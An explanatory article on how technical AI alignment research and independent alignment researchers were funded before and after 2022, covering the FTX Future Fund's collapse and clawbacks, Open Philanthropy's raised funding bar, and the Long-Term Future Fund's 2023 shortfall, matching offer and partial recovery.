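# Funding for technical AI alignment research and independent researchers after 2022

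## Who paid for alignment research before the end of 2022, and what "underfunded" can mean

Technical alignment research is theoretical or experimental work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it is engineering, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Interpretability researchers study how trained models work internally. Agent foundations researchers do work closer to pure mathematics and study what agency, goals and rational choice are for any sufficiently capable AI. Outside the AI companies, a small group of donors paid for most alignment research until late 2022. Several parts of the field then lost money, staff or host institutions while AI governance grew.

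AI governance is work on laws, institutions, company policies and international agreements for AI, including the related research, advocacy and public communication. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. For example, a lawyer drafting a rule that requires companies to report accidents is doing governance, while a mathematician looking for a training method that keeps a model honest is doing alignment research.

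Evaluations, the tests and benchmarks that measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves, fall between the two. The engineers who write them often do alignment research too, and nobody can tell whether a training method worked without some test of the result. But testing a model doesn't change it. If evaluators find that a model can help a novice break into a bank's network, the risk remains until a company holds the model back or a regulator steps in. Reuel and colleagues therefore put evaluations under "technical AI governance", technical work that informs or enforces decisions. They separate this from alignment, with some overlap, because the former does not aim to make systems safer directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors, covers evaluations in its chapter on risk assessment and has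 a separate chapter on building trustworthy systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes forward alignment, which trains systems to be aligned, from backward alignment, which evaluates and governs them. The choice of category affects funding totals, since anyone who counts evaluations as alignment research may see its funding rise in a year when money for alignment methods fell.

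### The workplaces and their funders

Alignment researchers worked in AI companies, in nonprofits, in universities or on their own. The companies paid salaries from revenue and investors' money. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture (a London start-up founded in 2022) all had safety teams. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese made a rough estimate of what these teams cost by multiplying each team's likely size by a typical salary, then roughly doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other overheads. This gave about $32 million a year for the four companies together, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The inputs are uncertain (Anthropic's team alone could have had anywhere from 10 to 40 people), and the staffing figures date from a little after 2022.

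Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley institute best known for agent foundations, depended on grants and donations. Their largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and gets its money mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances. The FTX Future Fund also gave heavily for part of 2022. Single donors sometimes gave large sums too. In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

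McAleese was "pretty sure" that most academic groups in AI safety depended on the same philanthropists as the nonprofits, and put the usual contribution of other academic funding at about $1 million a year. (The model behind that guess gives a range of $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much neighbouring computer science is included.) One philanthropic grant, $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, was meant to support the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, for five years. University groups had faced the expiry of such grants before. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) credits grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million, with a burst of small technical projects in 2016, and warns that a "funding cliff" might follow in 2018, when the academic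 grants ran out.

Independent researchers have no employer and usually live on a personal grant lasting 3 to 12 months. Their main funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that opened in 2017 and closed in 2026. Adam Shimi is a typical case. He had recently finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing when the LTFF gave him $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, according to its *May 2021* (2021) grant report.

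Grant sizes explain this sorting. In McAleese's overview, which includes some grants from after 2022, the median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's mean was $1.67 million because a few very large grants made up much of its total. A grantmaker has to read the plan, ask people about the applicant and arrange the payment for a grant of any size, and the hours shrink much less than the sum does. If one person can handle thirty grants a year, they move about $7.7 million at Open Philanthropy's median and $750,000 at the LTFF's. A funder with a lot to give away and few staff will tend to pay organisations, which can take a large sum, put people on a payroll and answer for the results. A grant to cover one person's rent and food for five months (roughly $25,000 at Shimi's rate) is too small for that funder to deal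 with, however good the research is.

Independent researchers mostly depended on small grantmakers, whose typical grant is tens of thousands of dollars, though Open Philanthropy also offered some grants to individuals who wanted to move into the field. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of these small grantmakers, got about 40 percent of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. An independent researcher could therefore lose their income because one of the fund's donors had changed plans.

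### What the totals count

McAleese's overview puts AI safety funding at about $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. The 2017 figure goes back to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose own page lists $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015, $6.56 million for 2016 and a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017, which its author called a very loose guess in February of that year. The 2019 figure comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It is an average of Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, plus a share of a guess about everyone else's giving. The 2017 forecast includes company spending and tries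 to assign money to the year when the work happened, while the 2019 estimate counts philanthropic grants. The field clearly grew, but these sources can't show by how much in any one year. Both totals also combine technical research with strategy and policy work, so neither measures funding for alignment alone.

Averaging was a sensible choice because a grant that funds several years of work can be recorded under a single year. Open Philanthropy's $11 million for the Berkeley centre is listed in the database under 2021, though it was meant to support about $2.2 million of work a year. Comparing 2021 with 2022 grant by grant therefore shows an $11 million drop that doesn't reflect a cut in the centre's annual support. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis of 107 grants, shows how little can be concluded from such data. Yearly totals rose by about $9 million a year on average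 from 2015 to 2021, but with only seven uneven totals, the trend fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The size of individual grants showed no trend.

Funders also give money to one another. A dollar that Open Philanthropy gave to the LTFF, and that the LTFF then gave to a researcher, appears in both funders' records, so McAleese had to subtract such transfers to avoid counting them twice. Counting reserves as spending would also inflate the total. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency, about twice what Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety by McAleese's count. McAleese was right to leave this gift off the chart, because very little of it had reached researchers.

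Other grants never appear in public, or appear under the wrong heading. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 LTFF grants worth $12.16 million in their report on grants up to April 2023, and noted that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked to be left out of the public reports. That is more than a tenth of the money from the fund that matters most for individuals. At the time of the 107-grant analysis, the downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database had only 3 grants under the AI risk heading, while the website had 107. Analysts who want finer categories must make their own. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted grants into categories such as policy, evaluations and interpretability, mostly by their titles. The sorting took a few hours, and the analysis warned that there were definitely errors. A "general support" grant to a group that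 does several kinds of work does not fit any single category.

Most counts leave out company spending. If McAleese's estimate of $32 million is roughly right, the omitted sum is of the same order of magnitude as all philanthropic funding in 2019. But including company spending also distorts the count. The Centre for Effective Altruism pointed out that when a researcher leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the recorded cost of their work rises about tenfold, though they may be doing much the same research.

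The balance between technical and non-technical work also shifted. In 2016 total spending doubled while budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20 percent, and the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that non-technical work was falling behind. Governance work grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes the same year, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical safety had about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while non-technical work had about 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025. The estimates are based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and some guesswork. The later count used a longer list of organisations, which may explain part of the apparent growth. The British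 institute appears in both the technical and non-technical categories, with 50 people under evaluations and 25 under governance.

### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call alignment research underfunded may mean that it gets less money than it used to (a cut), that funders turn down good applications because they have run out of money (a shortfall), or that it gets less than the work is worth (neglect). These don't always occur together. In a hypothetical field, for example, the only fund paid out $5 million last year.

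| What happens this year | The fund pays out | All good applications would cost | Spending that would do more good here than elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the researchers take company jobs and stop applying | $4m | $4m | $4m | A cut only |
| A training programme brings in many new applicants | $6m | $10m | $6m | A shortfall only |
| Few people know how to do the work, and all of them have grants | $6m | $6m | $20m | Neglect only |

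In the year of the cut, everyone who deserved a grant got one. In the year of the shortfall, the fund's spending rose by a fifth, but $4 million worth of good applications still went unfunded. A field can therefore have record funding and still disappoint many applicants. That last $4 million would have done more good in some other field, so a donor could reasonably decline to fill the gap. In the year of neglect, an extra $14 million would be well spent in the long run, but the fund could not spend it this year because someone must first train people to do the work.

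The three also need different evidence. A cut shows up in grant records, if one averages over enough years and keeps the categories fixed. Neglect depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is and how far research could reduce that risk, so the nearest thing to a measurement is an opinion poll. At a 2020 meeting of leaders in effective altruism, those who answered a survey wanted 28 percent of the movement's money and labour to go to AI, while 80,000 Hours estimated that it was getting 13 percent. By this measure, the respondents thought AI safety as a whole was neglected, even after several years of fast growth.

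Funding shortfalls are hard to see from outside. The LTFF accepted about 19 percent of proposals in one round of 2021 and 54 percent in another, but we can't tell which round was short of money without knowing how good the applications were. A fund can also raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it will approve a grant. It can then truthfully report that it funded everything above the bar, even if it rejected projects that would have passed a year earlier. Shortages also didn't affect the whole field at the same time. MIRI ended 2021 with enough money for about five years of spending and held no fundraiser.

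A good project can also go unfunded when a funder has the money for it. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, later wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited its technical grants, and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. To an applicant who gets no answer, this feels the same as a shortage of money, but another $10 million for Open Philanthropy would have done little for that applicant, while another grantmaker might have helped a good deal.

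## How the FTX bankruptcy removed a major funder

The FTX Future Fund made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened at the end of February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, as Howcroft reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). The fund closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt.

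The fund's staff treated the first year as a test of ways to give money away quickly. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes an open call for which they published a list of project ideas, kept the form short, advertised on Twitter and gave people three weeks to apply. The fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, or 4 percent. The staff thought the results were fine but not worth the hours they took, because they found few of the new founders they had hoped for.

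The FTX Future Fund's staff were keener on regranting, in which chosen individuals each get a budget to make grants on their own judgement. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* names a first group of 21 regrantors, and by April there were over 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended promising people to the staff, who checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

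Regranting avoided much of the difficulty with small grants, because the regrantor often knew the applicant and the staff did not have to assess them from scratch. Of the 168 regrants made by mid-June, 110 were for less than $50,000. These included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

| Channel, to mid-June 2022 | All grants | AI grants |
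|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 ($31m) | 60 ($11m) |
| Open call | 69 ($27m) | 15 ($5m) |
| Chosen by staff | 25 ($73m) | 1 (about $4m) |
| Total | 262 ($132m) | 76 ($20m) |

The staff's AI figures equal the total minus the other two channels. AI received only 15 percent of the fund's money, but regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. For someone who wanted a few months' pay to try alignment research, the regrantors were a real alternative to the LTFF.

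In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. His figure for February to June is $20 million, which matches the fund's own total for AI. The newsletter The Batch reported in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* that $30 million was earmarked for AI safety.

The largest technical grant, made through a regrantor, was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The argument for counting this as alignment work was that people could supervise such a system by checking the steps of its reasoning, and so keep control of tasks whose final answers they could not judge. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million through the open call to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Up to $490,000 went to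 a summer course in machine learning safety for as many as 100 students, and $50,000 went to a competition to detect hidden triggers in neural networks. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. Technical alignment research received less than the full $32 million, which also covers other projects, such as up to $250,000 for a survey asking AI experts when they expect machines to outperform people.

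### What happened to the grantees

The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, 2022), the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments.

Anyone still waiting for a promised grant lost it. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, counting on $158,000 from the fund, which had not arrived when FTX collapsed. Howcroft reports that his college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and that he left on 1 February. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects in all fields had received or were due more than $13 million.

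The fund's quick decisions had encouraged people to commit early. In June its staff had cited as a success a law student who turned down a law firm to work on biosecurity because the fund approved his grant within 24 hours. Such commitments can work out well if the funder lasts, but someone who has left a job or hired an assistant because of a promised grant can't easily reverse that decision nine months later.

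Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate (the legal body that gathers its assets for the creditors) can try to take back earlier payments, which is called a clawback. Payments made in the 90 days before the filing are especially exposed. For FTX that meant mid-August onwards, which is why McAleese left out grants made after 1 August. But the estate also pursued older payments. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had passed its FTX money on to others in May 2022 and still had to repay part of it. The August cut-off is a sensible way to count what the fund gave, but grants made before it could also be clawed back.

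In February 2023 the estate asked people who had received money from FTX to return it by the end of the month, and said that it might sue those who refused. Its statement did not mention the Future Fund by name. By April, about a dozen grantees had contacted one bankruptcy lawyer, and none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Many planned to wait, which was awkward for small organisations and students because they could not be sure of keeping the money.

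In November 2022, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding. It would consider people whose grants had never arrived and people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It judged them by the same standard as other applicants, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It did not expect to insure anyone against clawbacks. One commenter noted that insurance could have encouraged lawsuits, because an estate has little reason to sue a graduate student with no money unless an insurer can pay. Donors with $100,000 or more to give could add to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to forward suitable applications. Open Philanthropy recorded $753,162 for the career transitions of individual grantees and listed emergency grants to organisations separately, so the full sum was larger.

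The settlements varied. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) argues that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, and ARC returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC had other supporters willing to replace the money, and acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX funds. GiveWell and the organisation that had passed FTX's money to it each agreed to repay half of a $1.5 million grant, less costs. GiveWell's share was $625,000.

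The largest of these repayments came from Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several effective altruism organisations. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the sum as $26,786,503, the full amount its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. About $750,000 of the American charity's share had been meant for the LTFF, according to a commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* who had read the court filing. Effective Ventures said that it would not use new donations for the settlement. The court filing described lawsuits against many of the smaller recipients to whom the money had been passed on as uneconomical. GiveWell's settlement likewise protected the charities to which it had passed the money.

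Not every case ended in an agreement. In 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the main online forums for alignment research. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, a hostile account in the cryptocurrency press, reports a claim of $4.9 million, including a $2 million grant from March 2022.

The estate's two-year deadline for filing such suits passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that grantees were probably safe if nobody had sued them and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand, however, pointed out that the limit there was six years. Another grantee, now fairly sure of being able to keep the money, gave all of it to global health charities instead of spending it on the work it was meant for.

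### Poorer donors and a higher bar

Many grantees who had lost FTX funding turned to Open Philanthropy. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's own available assets fell by about half during 2022. Much of the loss came from its Meta shares, and the assets had recovered about half of the loss by March 2024. Donors who held cryptocurrency, which had funded the largest gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute in 2021, had also lost money. Bitcoin was worth about $17,000 when FTX failed, roughly a quarter of its peak a year earlier.

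In November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, paused most new "longtermist" commitments, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. He said Open Philanthropy was raising its funding bar because FTX's former grantees would now be competing for the same money, the value of that money had fallen, and the field kept growing. Only the first reason resulted directly from the bankruptcy, and Open Philanthropy would have raised its bar somewhat even if FTX had survived.

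The pause lasted until about the end of the year. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023) explains how the staff chose the new bar for funding. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from an 18-month period, and some from FTX's funds, by asking which of any two grants they would keep if they could make only one. They then calculated how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5 percent, spending about 8 percent of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5 percent uses it up in 50. They divided the ranking into tiers and set the bar to fit the budget.

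About 40 percent of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30 percent would have cleared it only under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent of the money would have cleared the bar.

Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, rather than fall by 45 percent, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. But it expected to end support for more projects than usual, while giving them time to plan.

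The old bar had also been unusually low. Berger cites Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy when FTX's commitments made money seem plentiful. The purchase would not have met the new bar, and Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell the venue. FTX's promises had made other funders more generous in early 2022 too, which affects any comparison between that period and 2023.

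The LTFF also raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022 and then had a gap in its own budget. Independent researchers who had hoped for a regrant and applied to the LTFF instead faced more competition for less money.

### Money spent and money expected

The Future Fund provided a large share of AI safety funding, but not most of it. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the LTFF together spent about $80 million on AI safety in 2023. If the Future Fund had given another $32 million that year, the total would have been about $112 million, so its absence removed a little over a quarter. The true share could be lower, since FTX may never have paid some of the grants in the $32 million, or higher, because the fund awarded that sum in about half a year and might have awarded twice as much in a full one.

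Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give far more than its early grants, with "tens of billions" going to reduce global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. If AI had kept its 15 percent share of the early grants, it would have received $1.5 billion of every $10 billion. Berger writes that the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropy for these risks by more than half.

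That loss also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. By default, it assumes that if a field's funding falls by 1 percent, the next dollar does about 1 percent more good, so halving expected funding roughly doubles the value of the next dollar. It therefore planned to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find enough grants that met the higher bar. In 2023 it mostly hired staff, and its grants in this area had not yet risen much.

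The tens of billions were a forecast about a company whose founder was later convicted of fraud, and Berger calls the forecast very wrong in hindsight. No alignment researcher ever had this money, so its loss was not a funding cut, and claims that the field lost billions are about the forecast. The forecast does help explain why people had trained for the field and started projects in 2022 as if money would stay easy to get. To estimate how much existing work lost its funding, it is better to start from the $32 million and subtract the projects that were not alignment research.

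The FTX Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors. By mid-June 2022 they had used about $31 million, roughly a third of it on AI. If they had spent the rest in the same proportions, about $25 million more would have gone to AI, much of it to individuals. They may have granted some of that before November, but any remaining money was lost when the fund collapsed.

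## The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall, recovery and closure

With the FTX regrantors gone, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the main place left to apply for a small alignment grant. Anyone could apply at any time, for any project that might improve the long-term future. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) reports 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. The fund approved 263 of them, for about $9.1 million in total, or an average of $34,600 each.

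EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and three other charitable funds, had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. About five managers at a time chose the LTFF's grants, and most of them had other jobs in the fields they were judging. In 2023 they included Lawrence Chan, who worked on safety standards for AI companies at ARC Evals; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student in AI safety at Cambridge; and Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure. EA Funds preferred working researchers and founders as managers because people who only make grants seldom find out whether their judgements were right. But evaluations had to wait until the managers had spare time, and urgent applications sometimes weren't answered in time.

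One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The fund could therefore support research that most of its managers did not understand or believe in. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of alignment based on learning theory. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had read little of the central theory and had found nobody who could explain it simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He also backed a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner. Habryka mostly disagreed with Turner's research directions, but he supported the grant because Turner kept getting more out of them than Habryka had expected.

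The fund explained the policy behind such choices in its next payout report after the one by Bergal and colleagues. If one manager was very excited about a project and the others were neutral, the fund leaned towards funding it, since a grant that everybody mildly likes is less likely to be a great success. Under this policy, the fund paid $99,330 for a group of AI safety websites, although two managers who had studied the application doubted that it met the bar.

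The fund had some successes. It gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months and also supported Hoagy Cunningham. They and their colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time and, one manager believed, later hired some of the independent researchers. That manager counted both lines of work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on.

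The LTFF kept little in reserve. Its managers evened out spending over a few months but did not usually save from one year to the next, because they thought donors could invest spare money better than the fund could and because donors had complained about funds that paid out slowly. They would raise or lower the bar for grants depending on the year's donations, so a drop in donations affected applicants within months.

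### The gap of August 2023

Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. In November 2022 its managers raised the minimum rating for a grant from 2.0 to 2.5, which would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year. They spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July they had $993,000 left. They put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met the minimum, and that summer they raised it again, to 2.9.

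Fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch, 2023) blamed the fall in donations mostly on the FTX collapse, which had also left other organisations asking the same donors for help. He also partly blamed weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices.

The fund was also separating from Open Philanthropy, which had provided 45 percent of its 2022 income, rather than 40 percent, according to Asya Bergal and colleagues. Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and Bergal's supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. After the Future Fund closed, both sides wanted small projects to depend less on a single funder. EA Funds also hoped the separation would make it easier for people to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which in turn wanted to limit the risk to its reputation. Bergal agreed to step down as chair, so the fund had to look for a new leader during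 a cash shortage.

Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors over six months, up to $3.5 million. An extra dollar from another donor now brought in two more, whereas before it might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less.

Linch's appeal that August put the shortfall at $4.1 million. The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month for six months on projects above their November 2022 bar, and they wanted another $200,000 towards running costs, for a total of $6.2 million. Based on past donations, they expected about $700,000 from individuals and another $1.4 million from the match, or $2.1 million in all.

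| | Other donors give | Open Philanthropy gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without an appeal | $0.7m | $1.4m | $2.1m |
| Full budget, no match | $6.2m | $0 | $6.2m |
| Full budget, 2:1 match with no cap | $2.07m | $4.13m | $6.2m |
| Full budget, 2:1 match capped at $3.5m | $2.7m | $3.5m | $6.2m |

Donors therefore had to give $2 million more than expected. The first $1.05 million would bring in $2.1 million and use up the match, leaving the last $950,000 unmatched.

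The offer could have been more generous than the old grants. Forty percent of the roughly $12 million that the fund paid out in 2022 is $4.8 million, or $2.4 million per half-year, while the match could bring in $3.5 million. But if donors gave only what the managers expected, Open Philanthropy would pay $1.4 million. The match was also less predictable than the old grants, because it would shrink whenever individual donors gave less, and they were already giving less. The match was not entirely new money for the field, since Open Philanthropy would probably have spent it on other grants meant to improve the long-term future.

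### What the managers could not fund

Chan had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, which he thought would require another $2 million to $3 million. Linch said the fund was on course to accept a much lower proportion. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including matching funds, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. One reason was that many participants in MATS, a mentored training programme for new alignment researchers, had applied for money to continue their projects, and their applications were urgent and better than usual.

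These statements come from a fundraising appeal, which was meant to make the need look pressing. Habryka's statement is more convincing because he also wrote that he had reservations about the fund and was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million.

The managers also published examples of what they would fund with more money. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Linch then picked applications at random from each budget level, and Linch combined them into fictional ones.

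| Raised for six months | Score needed | A grant this money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended PhD in theoretical computer science to study failures of advanced models for a year |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a PhD in machine learning to develop a new approach to interpretability for a year |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
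| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a PhD in computer science, whose earlier grant to learn machine learning safety had produced little, to move into agent foundations |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at an institute for six months |

The agent foundations applicant would have cleared the bar before November 2022 but not after. The applicant had a poor record, and a theoretical computer scientist appears at the top of the list, so this doesn't show that the managers had turned against theory. The higher bar mainly excluded people with little track record. Linch described a typical borderline case as a student or recent graduate of a leading university with some signs of ability and commitment, who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers. Most such applicants would have been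 just above the old bar and a little below the new one.

The list also helps to explain the gap, which could have arisen even if the fund's donors had remained as generous as before. Before November 2022, when the threshold was 2.0, too few applications met it for the fund to spend $7.5 million in any six months. By August 2023, keeping that threshold would have cost $7.5 million per half-year.

Later that year the Long-Term Future Fund described some of the most promising applications it had recently turned down. In one, a machine learning engineer asked for about $25,000 to continue research on the alignment and interpretability of a language model that plays chess.

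### Wentworth's claim and the Lightspeed round

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher living on an LTFF grant, wrote that money had become the main limit on alignment grantmaking. For some years, he said, grantmakers had mostly told him that they lacked good people and projects, but this had reversed within a month or two. He suggested that applicants might do better to ask for less, and that grants for training beginners made much less sense when funders could not support the researchers they already had. He was not a grantmaker and relied on casual conversations with people who were. He did not know whether the shortage would last.

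As evidence, he cited the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants, a new quick-grants programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Lightspeed Grants had invited requests of $5,000 to $5 million that summer and announced a budget of $5 million. It received about 600 applications, requesting around $150 million in total, or $350 million if applicants could have as much as they could use. One rejected applicant compared the budget with the $150 million requested and concluded that the programme could fund only about 3 percent of applications.

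The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported recommending $9.62 million in this round, nearly double the announced budget and about 6 percent of the sum requested. Its published list shows roughly 95 awards, so around one in six applications received funding. The money went to many kinds of work, including $493,000 to the alignment research group Orthogonal, $404,200 to a project on AI safety litigation and $100,400 to an agent foundations researcher. Another $197,659 went to the LTFF, so adding the two programmes' grants together would count that money twice.

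The $150 million is the total that applicants requested, and many of the requests may have been weak. A better measure is the $15 million to $20 million of grants that one of the round's evaluators thought would have met the usual standard at the LTFF and in earlier SFF rounds. After the awards, $5 million to $10 million of good applications would still have been unfunded. The gap was probably smaller, because SFF ran its own round at the same time, with similar applicants, and recommended another $9.16 million.

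Wentworth was right about small grants in mid-2023. But his two examples were not independent, because the LTFF and Lightspeed shared many applicants and Tallinn's money went to both. They are also weak evidence about Open Philanthropy, which was short of grantmaking staff.

### Recovery, at a smaller size

By 13 September the appeal had brought the LTFF about $1.1 million in donations and pledges, which matching raised to about $3.3 million. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. By 21 December donors had given at least $1.75 million, enough to claim the whole $3.5 million match. The appeal had therefore raised at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million the managers wanted. EA Funds' fund for community projects had the same matching offer but had claimed only $1.3 million of it by then.

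The LTFF's funding bar peaked around September 2023 and was back to its early 2023 level by June 2024. The managers then told donors that projects they had narrowly rejected in November would now narrowly pass. For applicants close to the bar, when they applied could matter more than what they proposed. The bar remained higher than before the FTX collapse, and the fund's payout reports show how much harder it had become to get a grant.

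| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16m | $5.36m |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

When it had less money, the fund supported fewer people rather than making smaller grants. Its acceptance rate halved, though a change in the mix of applicants may explain part of the drop.

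Linch puts the fund's payouts at $12 million in 2022, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $6.67 million for 2023 and $5.4 million for 2024. On these figures, payouts fell by 44 percent in one year and by 55 percent in two. But the 2022 figure is hard to reconcile with the payout report, which gives $12.16 million for the 16 months to April 2023. Together, the two figures would mean that the fund paid almost nothing in the first four months of 2023, when it was spending about $1 million a month. The $12 million may include payments on grants that the managers had approved in 2021. The 2023 total was only about 27 percent below the $9.1 million of grants from March 2022 to March 2023.

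The fund's AI safety spending was steadier after that, at about $4.3 million in 2023 and $4 million in 2024, according to McAleese's overview. But the fund had planned to pay out $8.4 million across all causes in 2024 and fell $3 million short. Low donations or slow evaluations could have caused the shortfall, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

The best figure for the years after 2024 is a running total. In August 2026, EA Funds counted more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to about $24 million, which leaves roughly $11 million for 2017 to 2021 and the year and a half after 2024 combined. The fund's annual grantmaking almost certainly never returned to its 2022 level.

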